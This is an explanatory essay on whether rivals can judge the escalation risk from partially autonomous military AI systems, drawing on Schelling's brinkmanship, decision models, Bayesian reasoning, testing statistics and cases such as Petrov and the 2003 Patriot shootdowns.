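# Can rivals judge the escalation risk created by partially autonomous AI systems?

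## What is a threat that leaves something to chance?

A threat that leaves something to chance is one that the threatener does not fully control whether to carry out. Defying it creates a risk of disaster, rather than the certainty that an ordinary threat promises. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) to explain how two nuclear-armed states could pressure each other when neither could sanely start a nuclear war. The idea became a standard part of nuclear strategy, and some strategists now apply it to military software that learns its behaviour from data, because such software could add another source of chance in a crisis.

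A threat that leaves something to chance is an idea from the theory of coercion, the use of threats to change what another state does. Coercion includes deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to start something, and compellence, which means making it act or stop something it has begun. Scholars generally think compellence is harder, partly because everyone can see the target give in. Both depend on the rival believing the threat.

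Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate. Suppose two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. The first warns that it will launch its missiles if the second seizes a disputed island. If the second seizes it anyway, launching would not recover the island and would invite retaliation against the first state's cities. The second state can work this out beforehand, so it has good reason to suspect a bluff. That suspicion is weakest when the threat is meant to deter an attack on the first state's homeland, and it grows as the stakes shrink.

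### From certain punishment to shared risk

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of a decision to cause one. A state that cannot credibly promise to choose disaster can still help create a situation in which disaster might happen without anyone choosing it.

Schelling pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the rope would drag both down. But either can step closer to the edge or dance about on loose gravel, which raises the chance that both will fall. The climber who cares less about the quarrel should want to stop first. This is brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side give way first. Schelling insisted that the brink is a curved slope that gets steeper, because a climber at a sharp edge would be safe until he decided to jump, and his partner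 could count on him not to.

In a real crisis, the element of chance comes from false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, misread intentions and subordinates who exceed their orders. Together these create escalation risk, the probability that a crisis grows into a much more destructive conflict, by choice, accident or misunderstanding. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example. President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba put pressure on Moscow by making it possible that somebody would open fire. During the quarantine, a confused American U-2 pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false missile warnings.

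A state may be able to tolerate a small risk of war even if its threat fails. Schelling noted that a state which creates a one-in-twenty chance of general war, and then fails to stop its rival, still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding the war. But the risk accumulates for as long as the threat continues. A risk of 1 per cent a week comes to nearly 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year, so such a threat suits only demands that the rival can meet quickly.

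Schelling's pure case of a threat that leaves something to chance was a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and on an unlucky number the box starts a total war. Its owner cannot switch it off before the rival complies. Very high odds of war would defeat the purpose, because war could start while the rival is getting ready to comply. The conditional risk is the probability of disaster if the rival crosses the line it was warned about, and the background risk is the probability of disaster even if it complies. Only the difference between them gives the rival a reason to comply.

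The owner of the box tells the rival the exact odds and demonstrates the mechanism, which does not happen in real crises. On the slope, neither the climbers nor the onlookers can say exactly how great the danger is. Schelling thought people were less likely to recognise and understand threats of this kind, since they may arise without anyone intending them. Nor can a government raise the risk by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. A rival that crosses the line once without disaster learns very little about whether the odds were one in twenty or one in a hundred, just as surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

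### Chance or choice?

Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists writing in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 2022/23, built their case on a gap in Schelling's argument, which is that accidents do not start nuclear wars by themselves. After a collision, a false alarm or a stray aircraft, some leader still has to decide to launch, and "barring a preexisting doomsday machine" that decision is as suicidal as it was before. The U-2 incidents of 1962 fit this reading well. Each frightened both governments but left them free to hold back, and they did. If leaders are rational and keep the final choice, it is unclear where the risk comes from. The political theorist Robert Powell had made the same point in 1985, arguing that Schelling's threat relies on an irrational act too implausible to leave anything to chance.

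In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a later exchange with their critics, the pair redrew the cliff to match, replacing the smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured, and can decide whether to climb back up or go further.

Their own answer is that a deliberate choice can still leave something to chance, because the people choosing are not reliably rational. Anger makes people accept more risk and expect to win, and a leader who has suffered an attack may want revenge even when it gains nothing. The threat works because the rival knows this and fears an irrational decision. Some experimental evidence is consistent with this view. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) found that several psychological mechanisms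 raised support for nuclear strikes, including the affect heuristic (judging by feeling) and psychic numbing (the dulling of concern as the number of victims grows). Survey respondents bear no responsibility for the result, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of these biases than of their strength in a head of government.

Leaders can also lose control through their subordinates. A leader who gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons adds people who might panic or disobey. Disobedience happens even in well-run forces. In September 1944, Sir Charles Portal instructed Sir Arthur Harris to concentrate British bombers on German oil and transport, but Harris went on bombing cities. But even when a leader delegates the decision, a person still has to choose whether to begin a suicidal war, and that person has the same reasons as the leader not to.

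Some scholars doubt that threats that leave something to chance have mattered much. The July crisis of 1914 is the standard example of events running out of control, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little basis for that claim. On his account, the German chancellor gave up on peace and let events take their course. Other historians dispute that reading. Joshua Rovner, one of the critics in the 2023 exchange, raised the possibility that such threats produce neither leverage nor escalation. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser write of a "brinkmanship myth", arguing that leaders in a crisis try to keep control and seldom give it away. If they are right, the old sources of chance were weak because people kept overruling them, and a source that people cannot easily overrule would be new.

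Machines might be such a source. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) take up the exception that Pauly and McDermott allowed for, the doomsday machine, and argue that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible. A computer does not take into account whether a launch is suicidal unless somebody has programmed it to. The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, so the exception is not purely fictional. Yet Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people still have to design and activate the system and, depending on the programming, may also have to refrain from overriding it. The decision is made earlier, when the system is switched on rather than when it fires. At that point disaster is still only a possibility, and a leader may find the step easier to take.

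### Systems that act unless someone stops them

Most military automation is far less autonomous than a doomsday machine, in which nobody can intervene once it is running. Partially autonomous systems fall between that extreme and systems in which a person approves every shot. They can take some consequential actions without new human approval, but people keep some power to set, supervise or stop them.

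An air-defence battery on a disputed coast can serve as an example. When its radar detects an approaching object, its software classifies the object as hostile or harmless. If the classification is "hostile", the battery fires after a ten-second countdown unless a crew member presses a stop button. Nobody approves each shot, but people decide where to put the battery, when to turn it on and how long the countdown lasts. The state that fields the battery is the operator, and the state whose aircraft fly past it is the rival.

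Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless aircraft in a thousand as a threat, and the crew catches nine of every ten such mistakes in time. One harmless aircraft in 10,000 then draws fire. If 200 harmless aircraft pass each day, that is one wrongful shot every 50 days on average. If a tired crew catches only half the mistakes during a crisis, the average interval drops to ten days, even though the software is the same. The crew may do worse still under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt. The risk therefore depends on both the battery and its crew, and it changes with conditions that a rival cannot easily observe.

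In Pauly and McDermott's climbing analogy, a wrongful shot drops both climbers onto a lower ledge. War has not yet begun, and governments must decide what to do next. The escalation risk therefore depends on both how often the system errs and how leaders react. With automated nuclear launch, an error could start a nuclear war with no decision by leaders in between. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) described a consensus among nuclear powers against automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz are more guarded. They write that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some level of public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

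Full automation also follows a different logic from Schelling's threat. Payne's 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence* contrasts the climbers with another of Schelling's images, two drivers speeding towards each other to see who will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves nothing to chance, because the car will then go straight whatever anyone wants. A perfectly reliable doomsday machine is the same kind of threat. The battery on the coast is closer to the climber on loose gravel, because its operator has some control over it but cannot promise to have enough.

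How much an outsider could work out about the battery depends on whether its software follows written rules or learned from data. In a rule-based system, designers specify when to fire, for example at anything above a certain speed, below a certain height and without a recognised identification signal. The rules can be badly chosen or receive false data, but someone who has read them can say in advance which aircraft would meet them. To train a learned system, engineers might instead give it many thousands of labelled radar tracks and let it adjust its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. No designer wrote down where "harmless" ends and "hostile" begins, and inspecting the numbers does not readily show it. Opacity means that a learned system's behaviour is hard to predict or explain by inspection. Schwartz and Horowitz expect opacity to allow errors that would be less likely in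 a hard-coded system, and they add that there is, fortunately, very little data from nuclear war to train on. Payne argues that not knowing what goes on inside the machines on either side ought to give everyone pause, and so work as "a force for stability". That conjecture assumes that people respond to opacity with caution.

The battery can set off escalation in two ways that call for different remedies. If it mistakes an airliner for a missile and shoots it down, the escalation is accidental, because nobody intended the action. If it correctly identifies a surveillance drone and shoots it down as its commanders wished, but the rival mistakes the loss for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, the escalation is inadvertent, because the commanders intended the action but did not foresee its effect on the other side. Better classification would prevent only the accidental kind. Learned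 systems make the distinction less clear, since a mistaken shot may happen without any broken part, when the software applies what it learned to a case that its training did not cover. Such a shot still counts as accidental, because no person meant to fire at that aircraft.

### What the rival has to know

Such a threat can deter a rival only if the risk is legible, meaning that an observer can work out that the risk exists, what triggers it and roughly how large it is. A rival facing the battery would need to know four things.

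1. That the system exists. A state cannot fear a mechanism it has never heard of, and Payne's driver gains nothing by discarding the wheel unless the other driver sees it go.
2. That it is switched on. A battery in automatic mode may look just like one whose crew approves every shot. Schwartz and Horowitz hold that a claim to have built and activated an automated launch system can work even when the rival is unsure of it, provided the rival gives it more than a zero probability. They suggest that demonstrations, public statements and private messages could each raise that probability.
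3. What triggers it. Without this the rival cannot tell which of its own actions are dangerous, and so cannot buy safety by avoiding them. An operator can publish a rule. It can describe a learned boundary only approximately, and may not know the boundary well itself.
4. How often it errs, with its crew, under the conditions of a crisis. A rival's guess here may well be too low. Johnson describes two biases that lead people to underestimate accidental risk: leaders overrate their own control of events, and they tend to see an adversary as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. A rival that thinks this way will take the battery for a well-supervised weapon that fires only when its owner wants it to.

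## How does deterrence depend on the rival's estimate of the risk?

A rival decides whether to cross the line based on its own estimate of the risk. If that estimate is too low, a threat can fail even though the danger is real. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg set out a threat as a table of choices in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish it. Ellsberg stressed that estimates of the payoffs and risks are subjective. A small model, using only illustrative numbers, shows how much deterrence depends on these estimates.

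### The point at which a rival gives way

Suppose the rival wants to fly a one-day patrol past the air-defence battery on the disputed coast. If it keeps its aircraft at home, it concedes, which has a value of 0 in the model. If it flies the patrol and nothing goes wrong, it gains V. But with probability p the patrol leads to disaster, a loss of D. This probability covers the whole chain from a wrongful shot to a major war, including what leaders do after the shot.

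The expected payoff from holding firm is (1 − p)V − pD, or V − p(V + D), which is positive only when p is below V/(V + D). The rival holds firm if its estimate of p is below this threshold and concedes if its estimate is higher.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, disaster means a loss of 990, and p is the probability of disaster. The expected payoff from holding firm is then 10 − 1,000p. It falls by 10 with each extra percentage point of risk and reaches zero at the threshold of 1 per cent.

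A rival that puts the risk at 0.5 per cent expects to gain 5, so it sends the patrol. If the true risk is 3 per cent, the patrol actually has an expected loss of 20, and the operator has created three times as much risk as it needed without deterring the rival. If the rival instead believes the risk is 3 per cent when it is really 0.5 per cent, it doesn't send the patrol and gives up an expected gain of 5, which suits the operator.

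Many errors in the rival's estimate don't affect its choice, because it only has to know which side of the threshold the risk is on. If it believes the risk is 3 per cent when it is really 8 per cent, it is badly wrong and still makes the right choice. But the threshold falls as the disaster gets worse. If the disaster meant a loss of 90 instead of 990, the rival would have to judge whether the risk was above or below 10 per cent, and a modest number of past incidents might be enough to tell. Distinguishing a risk of 0.5 per cent from one of 3 per cent takes far more evidence, and nuclear crises are too rare to provide it.

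### Compliance has to be safer than defiance

In the model so far, conceding carries no risk. But a battery that sometimes mistakes an airliner for a missile endangers people far from the forbidden line, so the rival has to weigh the conditional risk against a background risk that remains even if it concedes.

| Background risk | Conditional risk | Payoff from complying | Payoff from defying | Gain from defying |
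|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 10% | 13% | −99 | −120 | −21 |
| 10% | 10% | −99 | −90 | +9 |

Adding ten percentage points to both risks makes the rival much worse off but barely affects its choice. The gain from defying moves from −20 to −21 only because the rival is now ten percentage points more likely to miss out on its prize of 10. If the battery is equally dangerous to everybody, as in the bottom row, the rival may as well defy, so a system can be frightening and still fail to deter.

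The rival can also estimate the risk of defiance correctly and still make the wrong choice. Suppose that defiance carries a 3 per cent risk and compliance none, but the rival believes that compliance carries 2.5 per cent. It expects to lose 20 by defying and nearly 25 by complying, so it defies, although it would have lost nothing by complying. A survey on automated threats therefore has to cover both risks, because estimates of the risk of defiance alone do not show whether the threat works.

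In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025), a political scientist at Columbia University, applies the same requirement to military AI. Following Schelling, she writes that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance that a rival who complies will not be punished anyway. She expects that autonomy may make a threat more credible, if the operator can find a way to signal it. But autonomy may also undermine the reassurance if the operator has delegated decisions that it cannot easily take back, and the rival's uncertainty about whether it can take them back may be enough. Speed causes a similar problem, since a punishment that arrives within seconds may be impossible to halt once the rival has complied. The essay offers these as propositions for others to test and has no data on how often either effect occurs.

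Background risk also gives the rival a reason to attack the system itself. Suppose the rival could remove this risk completely by destroying the battery, at a loss of 50. A rival that puts the risk at 10 per cent expects to lose 99 by leaving the battery alone, so it would attack. If the true risk is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss from leaving the battery alone is only about 5, and the attack leaves the rival about 45 worse off. Attacking breaks even at a background risk of about 5 per cent.

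A real attack might itself start the war, but the rival in this example would still attack if it thought the strike had a 4 per cent chance of causing the disaster. The expected cost would be 50 plus about 40, which is less than 99. A rival becomes more cautious when it overestimates the conditional risk, but overestimating the background risk can make it more likely to attack.

### What a quiet month teaches

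Crises last for days or weeks, and a daily risk of 1 per cent compounds to about 26 per cent over 30 days. If the rival has to hold out for the whole month to win its prize of 10, its expected net loss is about 250, even though the gamble looks even on any single day. A rival that judges each day separately can therefore accept a total risk that it would have refused at the start. To keep the month's total at 1 per cent, the daily risk would have to be about one in 3,000.

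The rival's beliefs also change over time. Suppose a third country's aircraft fly the contested route every day, and the rival watches what happens to them before deciding on its own one-day patrol. The rival thinks the battery is equally likely to be harmless, with a daily risk of 0, or dangerous, with a daily risk of 6 per cent. Its average estimate is 3 per cent, well above the threshold, so it waits.

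Thirty days pass without incident. A harmless battery was certain to produce such a month, while a dangerous one had a 16 per cent chance of doing so (0.94^30). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the rival's probability that the battery is dangerous falls from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent. Its average estimate of the risk drops to about 0.8 per cent. That estimate fell below the 1 per cent threshold on the 27th quiet day, so the rival now expects a small gain from flying. But the battery itself has not changed, and if it is dangerous, the patrol still has an expected payoff of −50.

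The rival can reasonably treat quiet months as evidence of safety. If its starting odds were sound, it would be right about six times in seven to think the battery harmless. But this reasoning assumes that the risk stays the same from day to day, and the battery's crew catches fewer mistakes when it is tired. A month of calm traffic is weak evidence about the first night of a crisis, when the rival is most likely to fly. A rival that has kept its own aircraft at home and has nobody else to watch can learn about the background risk from quiet days, but almost nothing about what happens to those who cross the line.

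How quickly the rival's confidence grows depends on the range of risks it considered possible at the start. A rival that started with equal odds on 2 per cent and 4 per cent has the same average of 3 per cent, but after 30 quiet days its estimate is still 2.7 per cent, because neither possibility makes a quiet month very surprising. The rival that thought the battery might be entirely harmless lowers its estimate much faster. This matters for learned systems because their opacity makes a wide range of starting beliefs reasonable.

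### When vagueness deters more

In the model, a rival facing a single decision acts on the average of the risks it thinks possible, rather than assuming the worst, because its expected payoff depends only on that average. A battery known to carry a 3 per cent risk therefore deters it as well as one that carries either 0 or 6 per cent with equal odds, and the operator gains nothing from a wider range with the same average.

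The vague battery deters less over a longer exposure. A known daily risk of 3 per cent compounds to 60 per cent over 30 days. The vague battery's risk reaches only 42 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that it poses no danger, however long the rival stays.

Real people often do care about the width of the range. Ellsberg showed this with two urns, one holding equal numbers of red and black balls and the other holding them in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the known urn whether they bet on red or black. The blog post *Daniel Ellsberg has died* explains why no single probability fits both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half, but someone who prefers it for black must think that chance is above one half. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

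A simple way to add vagueness to the model is to let the rival act on a figure between the lowest and highest risks it considers possible. Vagueness can then strengthen or weaken deterrence. A rival that knows the risk is 0.8 per cent flies, because that is below the threshold. If the risk could be anything from 0 to 1.6 per cent, the average is the same, but a cautious rival that acts on a figure three-quarters of the way up the range treats the risk as 1.2 per cent and stays at home. A known risk of 3 per cent would stop the rival, but if the range is 0 to 6 per cent, a hopeful rival that acts on a figure one-tenth of the way up treats the risk as 0.6 per cent and flies.

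A wide range of possible risks deters a rival more than a known risk equal to the range's average only under fairly narrow conditions. The known risk must be too low to deter the rival by itself, part of the range must lie above the level that would deter it, and the rival must give extra weight to the higher risks in the range. Experiments can test whether people do this when the possible outcome is an unlikely but very large loss.

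Experiments conflict on whether people are averse to unknown odds when they face an unlikely loss. *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018) found the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but with losses or lower likelihoods, people were mostly neutral or even preferred the unknown odds. A nuclear disaster is an unlikely loss, so this finding counts against the hope that a vague risk will frighten a rival. However, an earlier version of the paper reported that existing experiments pointed to aversion for unlikely losses.

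Research on law enforcement is more favourable to vagueness. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* showed 1,147 experienced drivers videos of a speeding car and varied the circumstances. Drivers generally chose to speed less as the chance of being caught became more ambiguous. The effect was stronger when they thought the chance was low than when they thought it was high, which roughly matches the pattern in the model. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms*, a laboratory experiment on lying, gave subjects a known 20 per cent chance of an inspection and varied what they knew about the fine. Telling them only the minimum or only the maximum fine deterred more lies than a fixed fine or an openly random one, though the average fine was always the same.

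That experiment made the size of the punishment vague but left its probability known, whereas opacity in a military system mostly makes the probability uncertain. Drivers also face a modest penalty and get many chances to learn. Overall, the evidence shows that vagueness can deter, but an operator could not count on it. A rival that keeps watching can lose the fear that vagueness created, as the quiet month showed.

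### When both sides can bid up the risk

In the model so far, only the rival makes a choice. In a crisis, both sides decide how long to hold on, and each has its own threshold. Robert Powell calls this threshold resolve, the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would run in order to prevail. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gave it as R = (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the gain from prevailing, s the loss from submitting and d the loss if events get out of control. When s is 0, this is V/(V + D). If the humiliation of backing down raised the rival's s from 0 to 10, its threshold in the running example would double to 2 per cent.

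Powell's model treats brinkmanship as an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The chance that the crisis has run out of control rises with time, and each state decides how long to stay in. The state willing to stay longer prevails unless disaster strikes first. Both states run the same risk, which depends on when the loser quits. Because the loser runs this risk and gains nothing, a state that knows it is less resolute has no reason to enter the crisis. In this model, crises therefore happen only when the states are unsure which of them is more resolute.

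States also stop well short of the most risk they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent would accept a 10 per cent risk for certain victory, but it runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because staying a little longer only slightly raises the chance that the other side will quit. The theory is therefore consistent with leaders who hate running risks, a point Powell makes against critics who think brinkmanship requires recklessness.

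All this uncertainty concerns resolve. Both states know how fast the risk is rising, and they cannot change its speed. Powell cites a 1986 result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that, under these assumptions, states leave crises sooner if the danger rises faster, and the total risk they run stays the same. If this applied to the battery, an error-prone system would shorten the crisis without making it more dangerous overall.

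The reassurance disappears if a state misjudges how fast the danger grows. Suppose a state is willing to run a total risk of 1.5 per cent and thinks the danger grows by 0.1 per cent a day, so it plans to stay for 15 days. If the true figure is 0.6 per cent a day, by the time it leaves it will have run a risk of 8.6 per cent, nearly six times what it was willing to accept.

Besides waiting, states can sometimes bring in more forces, which improves their chance of winning but may also raise the chance of escalation. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, built this trade-off into the auction. In the revised model, a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the resolute one. Powell finds that the more risk extra force adds, the less likely large conflicts become and the more likely small ones become, a pattern strategists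 call the stability–instability paradox. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed state only if, among other conditions, the challenger has a limited option that can succeed without crossing the escalation threshold it wants to respect. A challenger can hardly plan such an option if it does not know what would set off the other side's automated defences.

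Brinkmanship describes only some nuclear crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats it as one of four models, each suited to different circumstances, and attributes some of the field's conflicting findings to the habit of looking for a single logic. The brinkmanship model is most useful when neither side would choose nuclear war but both believe it might happen anyway.

### When more risk weakens the defender

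A defender is also exposed to the risk it creates. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a dispute between nuclear powers in which an ordinary war can turn nuclear by accident. The defender first chooses how strongly to arm. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. A war ends in victory for one side or in a nuclear exchange, and the longer it lasts, the more chances there are for an exchange.

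Schram gives each kind of ending a hazard rate, its likelihood per unit of time. The rate for a nuclear exchange, n, is higher for states that are accident-prone or that automate or decentralise launch decisions. The rate for a conventional ending is α/(q(1 − q)), where q (Schram's p) is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace of the war, so lopsided wars tend to be shorter than even ones. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates.

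With illustrative values of 0.25 for α and 0.03 for n, an evenly matched war has a 2.9 per cent chance of going nuclear. If the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war is likely to end sooner, and the chance of it going nuclear falls to 1.1 per cent. Extra forces can therefore lower the nuclear risk, which does not happen in Powell's model. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly, and why India sent tens of thousands of extra soldiers and police to Kashmir in 2019. Both cases fit, but governments have many other reasons to end a challenge quickly, as Schram accepts in the Hungarian case.

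In Schram's model, deterrence requires that the challenger expect to lose by fighting and that the defender be willing to fight. A higher nuclear risk (n) makes war worse for both. When both sides care a great deal about the disputed territory, the defender's willingness is not in doubt, and the added danger helps deter the challenger. When neither cares very much, the added danger makes the defender reluctant to fight. The challenger sees this and takes the territory, expecting no resistance. The defender then needs more conventional forces to stay credible, and it may decide that the territory is not worth the expense. Overall, raising the nuclear risk makes war rarer in the model, but partly because defenders give in more often.

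Some of the model's assumptions fit automated systems poorly. Risk in the model depends on how long the fighting lasts, but a fast automated defence might do most of its damage in the first minutes. Schram leaves for later research the possibility that rapid decisions are themselves dangerous. The risk also exists only once a war has begun, so a challenger that doesn't start one faces no risk. Schram excludes the Cuban missile crisis for this reason, since the danger there arose without a war. In Powell's auction, backing down also ends the danger. Because neither model includes background risk, neither can represent a rival that attacks the source of such risk out of fear.

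Both sides in Schram's model also know n. He tests a version with hidden information, but there the defender hides how much it values the territory. If the challenger believed that n was 0.005 when it was really 0.03, it would put the chance of a nuclear exchange in an even war at 0.5 per cent instead of 2.9 per cent. A defender that knew the true figure would be more reluctant to fight, while the challenger would feel little of the fear that was supposed to offset that reluctance. If instead the defender underrates the danger of its own system and the challenger does not, the defender is readier to fight, and a challenger that notices this has more reason to stay away. An operator's misplaced confidence in its own system could therefore strengthen its threat, but could also lead it into a war that it would have avoided had it known the odds.

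## Can operators know how much risk their own AI system creates?

An operator can measure how often its system fails if failures are fairly common and the conditions are easy to repeat. A small risk that appears only in a crisis is much harder to measure. In the running example, the rival gave way at a 1 per cent risk of disaster per patrol, and directly checking a figure like that would take hundreds of patrols under crisis conditions. The operator can at least read the code, question the crew and rerun the tests, which the rival cannot. But it cannot honestly tell the rival more about the system's risk than it knows itself.

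### How many trials a small risk needs

Suppose the operator disconnects the air-defence battery's launchers, lets n harmless aircraft fly past and finds that the battery would have fired at none of them. If the true chance of a wrongful shot is p per aircraft, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. This equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would produce this result less than one time in twenty. So n independent, representative trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

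In the earlier example, the battery and its crew together fired on one harmless aircraft in 10,000. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. If 200 harmless aircraft pass each day, 30,000 pass in five months, so an operator could realistically establish the error rate in ordinary traffic.

Escalation risk is harder to measure from experience. To keep the total risk of a month-long stand-off at 1 per cent, the daily risk would have to stay near one in 3,000. An operator would need about 9,000 crisis days without a disaster, or nearly 25 years of continuous crisis, to confirm that figure. Even then, it would know only an upper limit. The true risk could be anywhere between zero and one in 3,000, so an operator that treats the limit as its best estimate may think its system more dangerous than it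 is.

### Why crises break both assumptions

Trials are representative if they come from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in use. Recent wars have supplied some of the data that engineers want. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that American forces heavily used Maven, a system that helps staff identify targets, when they struck thousands of targets in Iran. A campaign like that yields many examples of vehicles and buildings but almost none of a crisis between nuclear powers that both hope to avoid war, because few such crises have happened. Engineers fill the gap with exercises and simulations. A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the behavior of its aircraft is based on its programmers' expectations.

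Early in a real crisis, airlines may divert flights onto new routes, pilots may switch off the signals that identify their aircraft, and both sides may jam radar. A learned system still returns an answer when its training data contains nothing similar, and it may do so with high confidence.

Suppose the battery fires on one harmless aircraft in 10,000 on ordinary days but on one in 50 under heavy jamming, which happens one day in a hundred. The average rate over all traffic is only about three in 10,000, but on a jammed day with 200 harmless aircraft, the battery would fire on about four. Five months of testing in clear conditions would not measure the rate under jamming. The rival also decides when to jam and where to fly, so a random sample of past traffic is a poor guide to the cases it will pick.

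Independence fails for a different reason. Trials are independent if, once the overall failure rate is known, the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Suppose the 30,000 simulated trials consist of 300 scenarios with 100 small variations of each. If the battery either passes or fails all the variations of a scenario together, the operator effectively has 300 trials, and the bound is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. A correlation of only 0.1 between variations of the same scenario cuts the effective number of trials to about 2,750 and raises the bound to about 0.11 per cent. In the field, fifty batteries with identical software may all misread the same kind of jamming on the same night, so fifty batteries without an incident are much weaker evidence of safety than fifty independent ones would be.

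After each software update, the results of earlier trials may no longer apply. If the operator updates the battery each month and trusts only trials of the current version, it never has data on more than about 6,000 aircraft, and its bound never gets below one in 2,000. It can replay old radar recordings through the new version in a few hours, which would catch many mistakes that an update introduces, but the recordings contain only situations that the operator already knew about. If the operator stops updating, its trials still describe the software in use, but the rival's aircraft and tactics keep changing.

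### Two systems that react to each other

The risk also depends on how the rival's systems respond. In one well-documented case from financial markets, automated systems behaved as their owners intended but together produced a disaster.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, before most of the sudden drop reversed within about 20 minutes. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators traced this "flash crash" to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to each other, which raised volume and made the program sell faster even though real demand was shrinking. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts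 but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. A safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Testing the selling program by itself would probably have found no malfunction, because the danger came from how other programs reacted to it. People still disagreed about the cause even with complete trading records. US prosecutors later partly blamed a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the market.

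Suppose each automated action by one side prompts an average of r further automated actions by the other. One mistaken shot by the battery then starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − r) actions, counting the first. The average is two actions at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. At 1 or above, it has no limit unless people intervene or one side runs out of weapons. The operator can measure how its own system reacts, but r also depends on the rival's software, which the rival keeps secret. If the rival's next update raises r from 0.5 to 0.9, each mistake by the battery starts a chain five times as long, even though the battery is unchanged. In a military crisis, nobody has the authority to stop both sides for five seconds, as the exchange did.

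### Whether people catch the mistakes

Operators often count on their crews to stop errors that testing missed. The best-known success came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre. The satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

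Petrov used knowledge that the machine lacked, which is the main argument for keeping people involved. But the operator cannot estimate from his one decision how often people would catch a false alarm. Petrov later said that he thought the odds were about even, and he believed that a colleague with more conventional military training might have reported an attack.

Twenty years later, American crews did not catch the errors of their Patriot air-defence systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because the units habitually relied on automated settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had classified the aircraft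 as an anti-radar missile. The classification criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radar missile worldwide and were far too broad for the threat Iraq posed.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board noted in 2005 that about 60 Patriot units had operated among some 41,000 coalition flights, giving them millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Two fatal mistakes are therefore consistent with a very low error rate per chance. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about three million trials without an error to show that the rate was below one in a million. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, treating a system on his own side as a threat.

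Experiments give a rough idea of how often people accept a machine's mistakes. For a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most judgements, an adviser recommended an answer and the participant could switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

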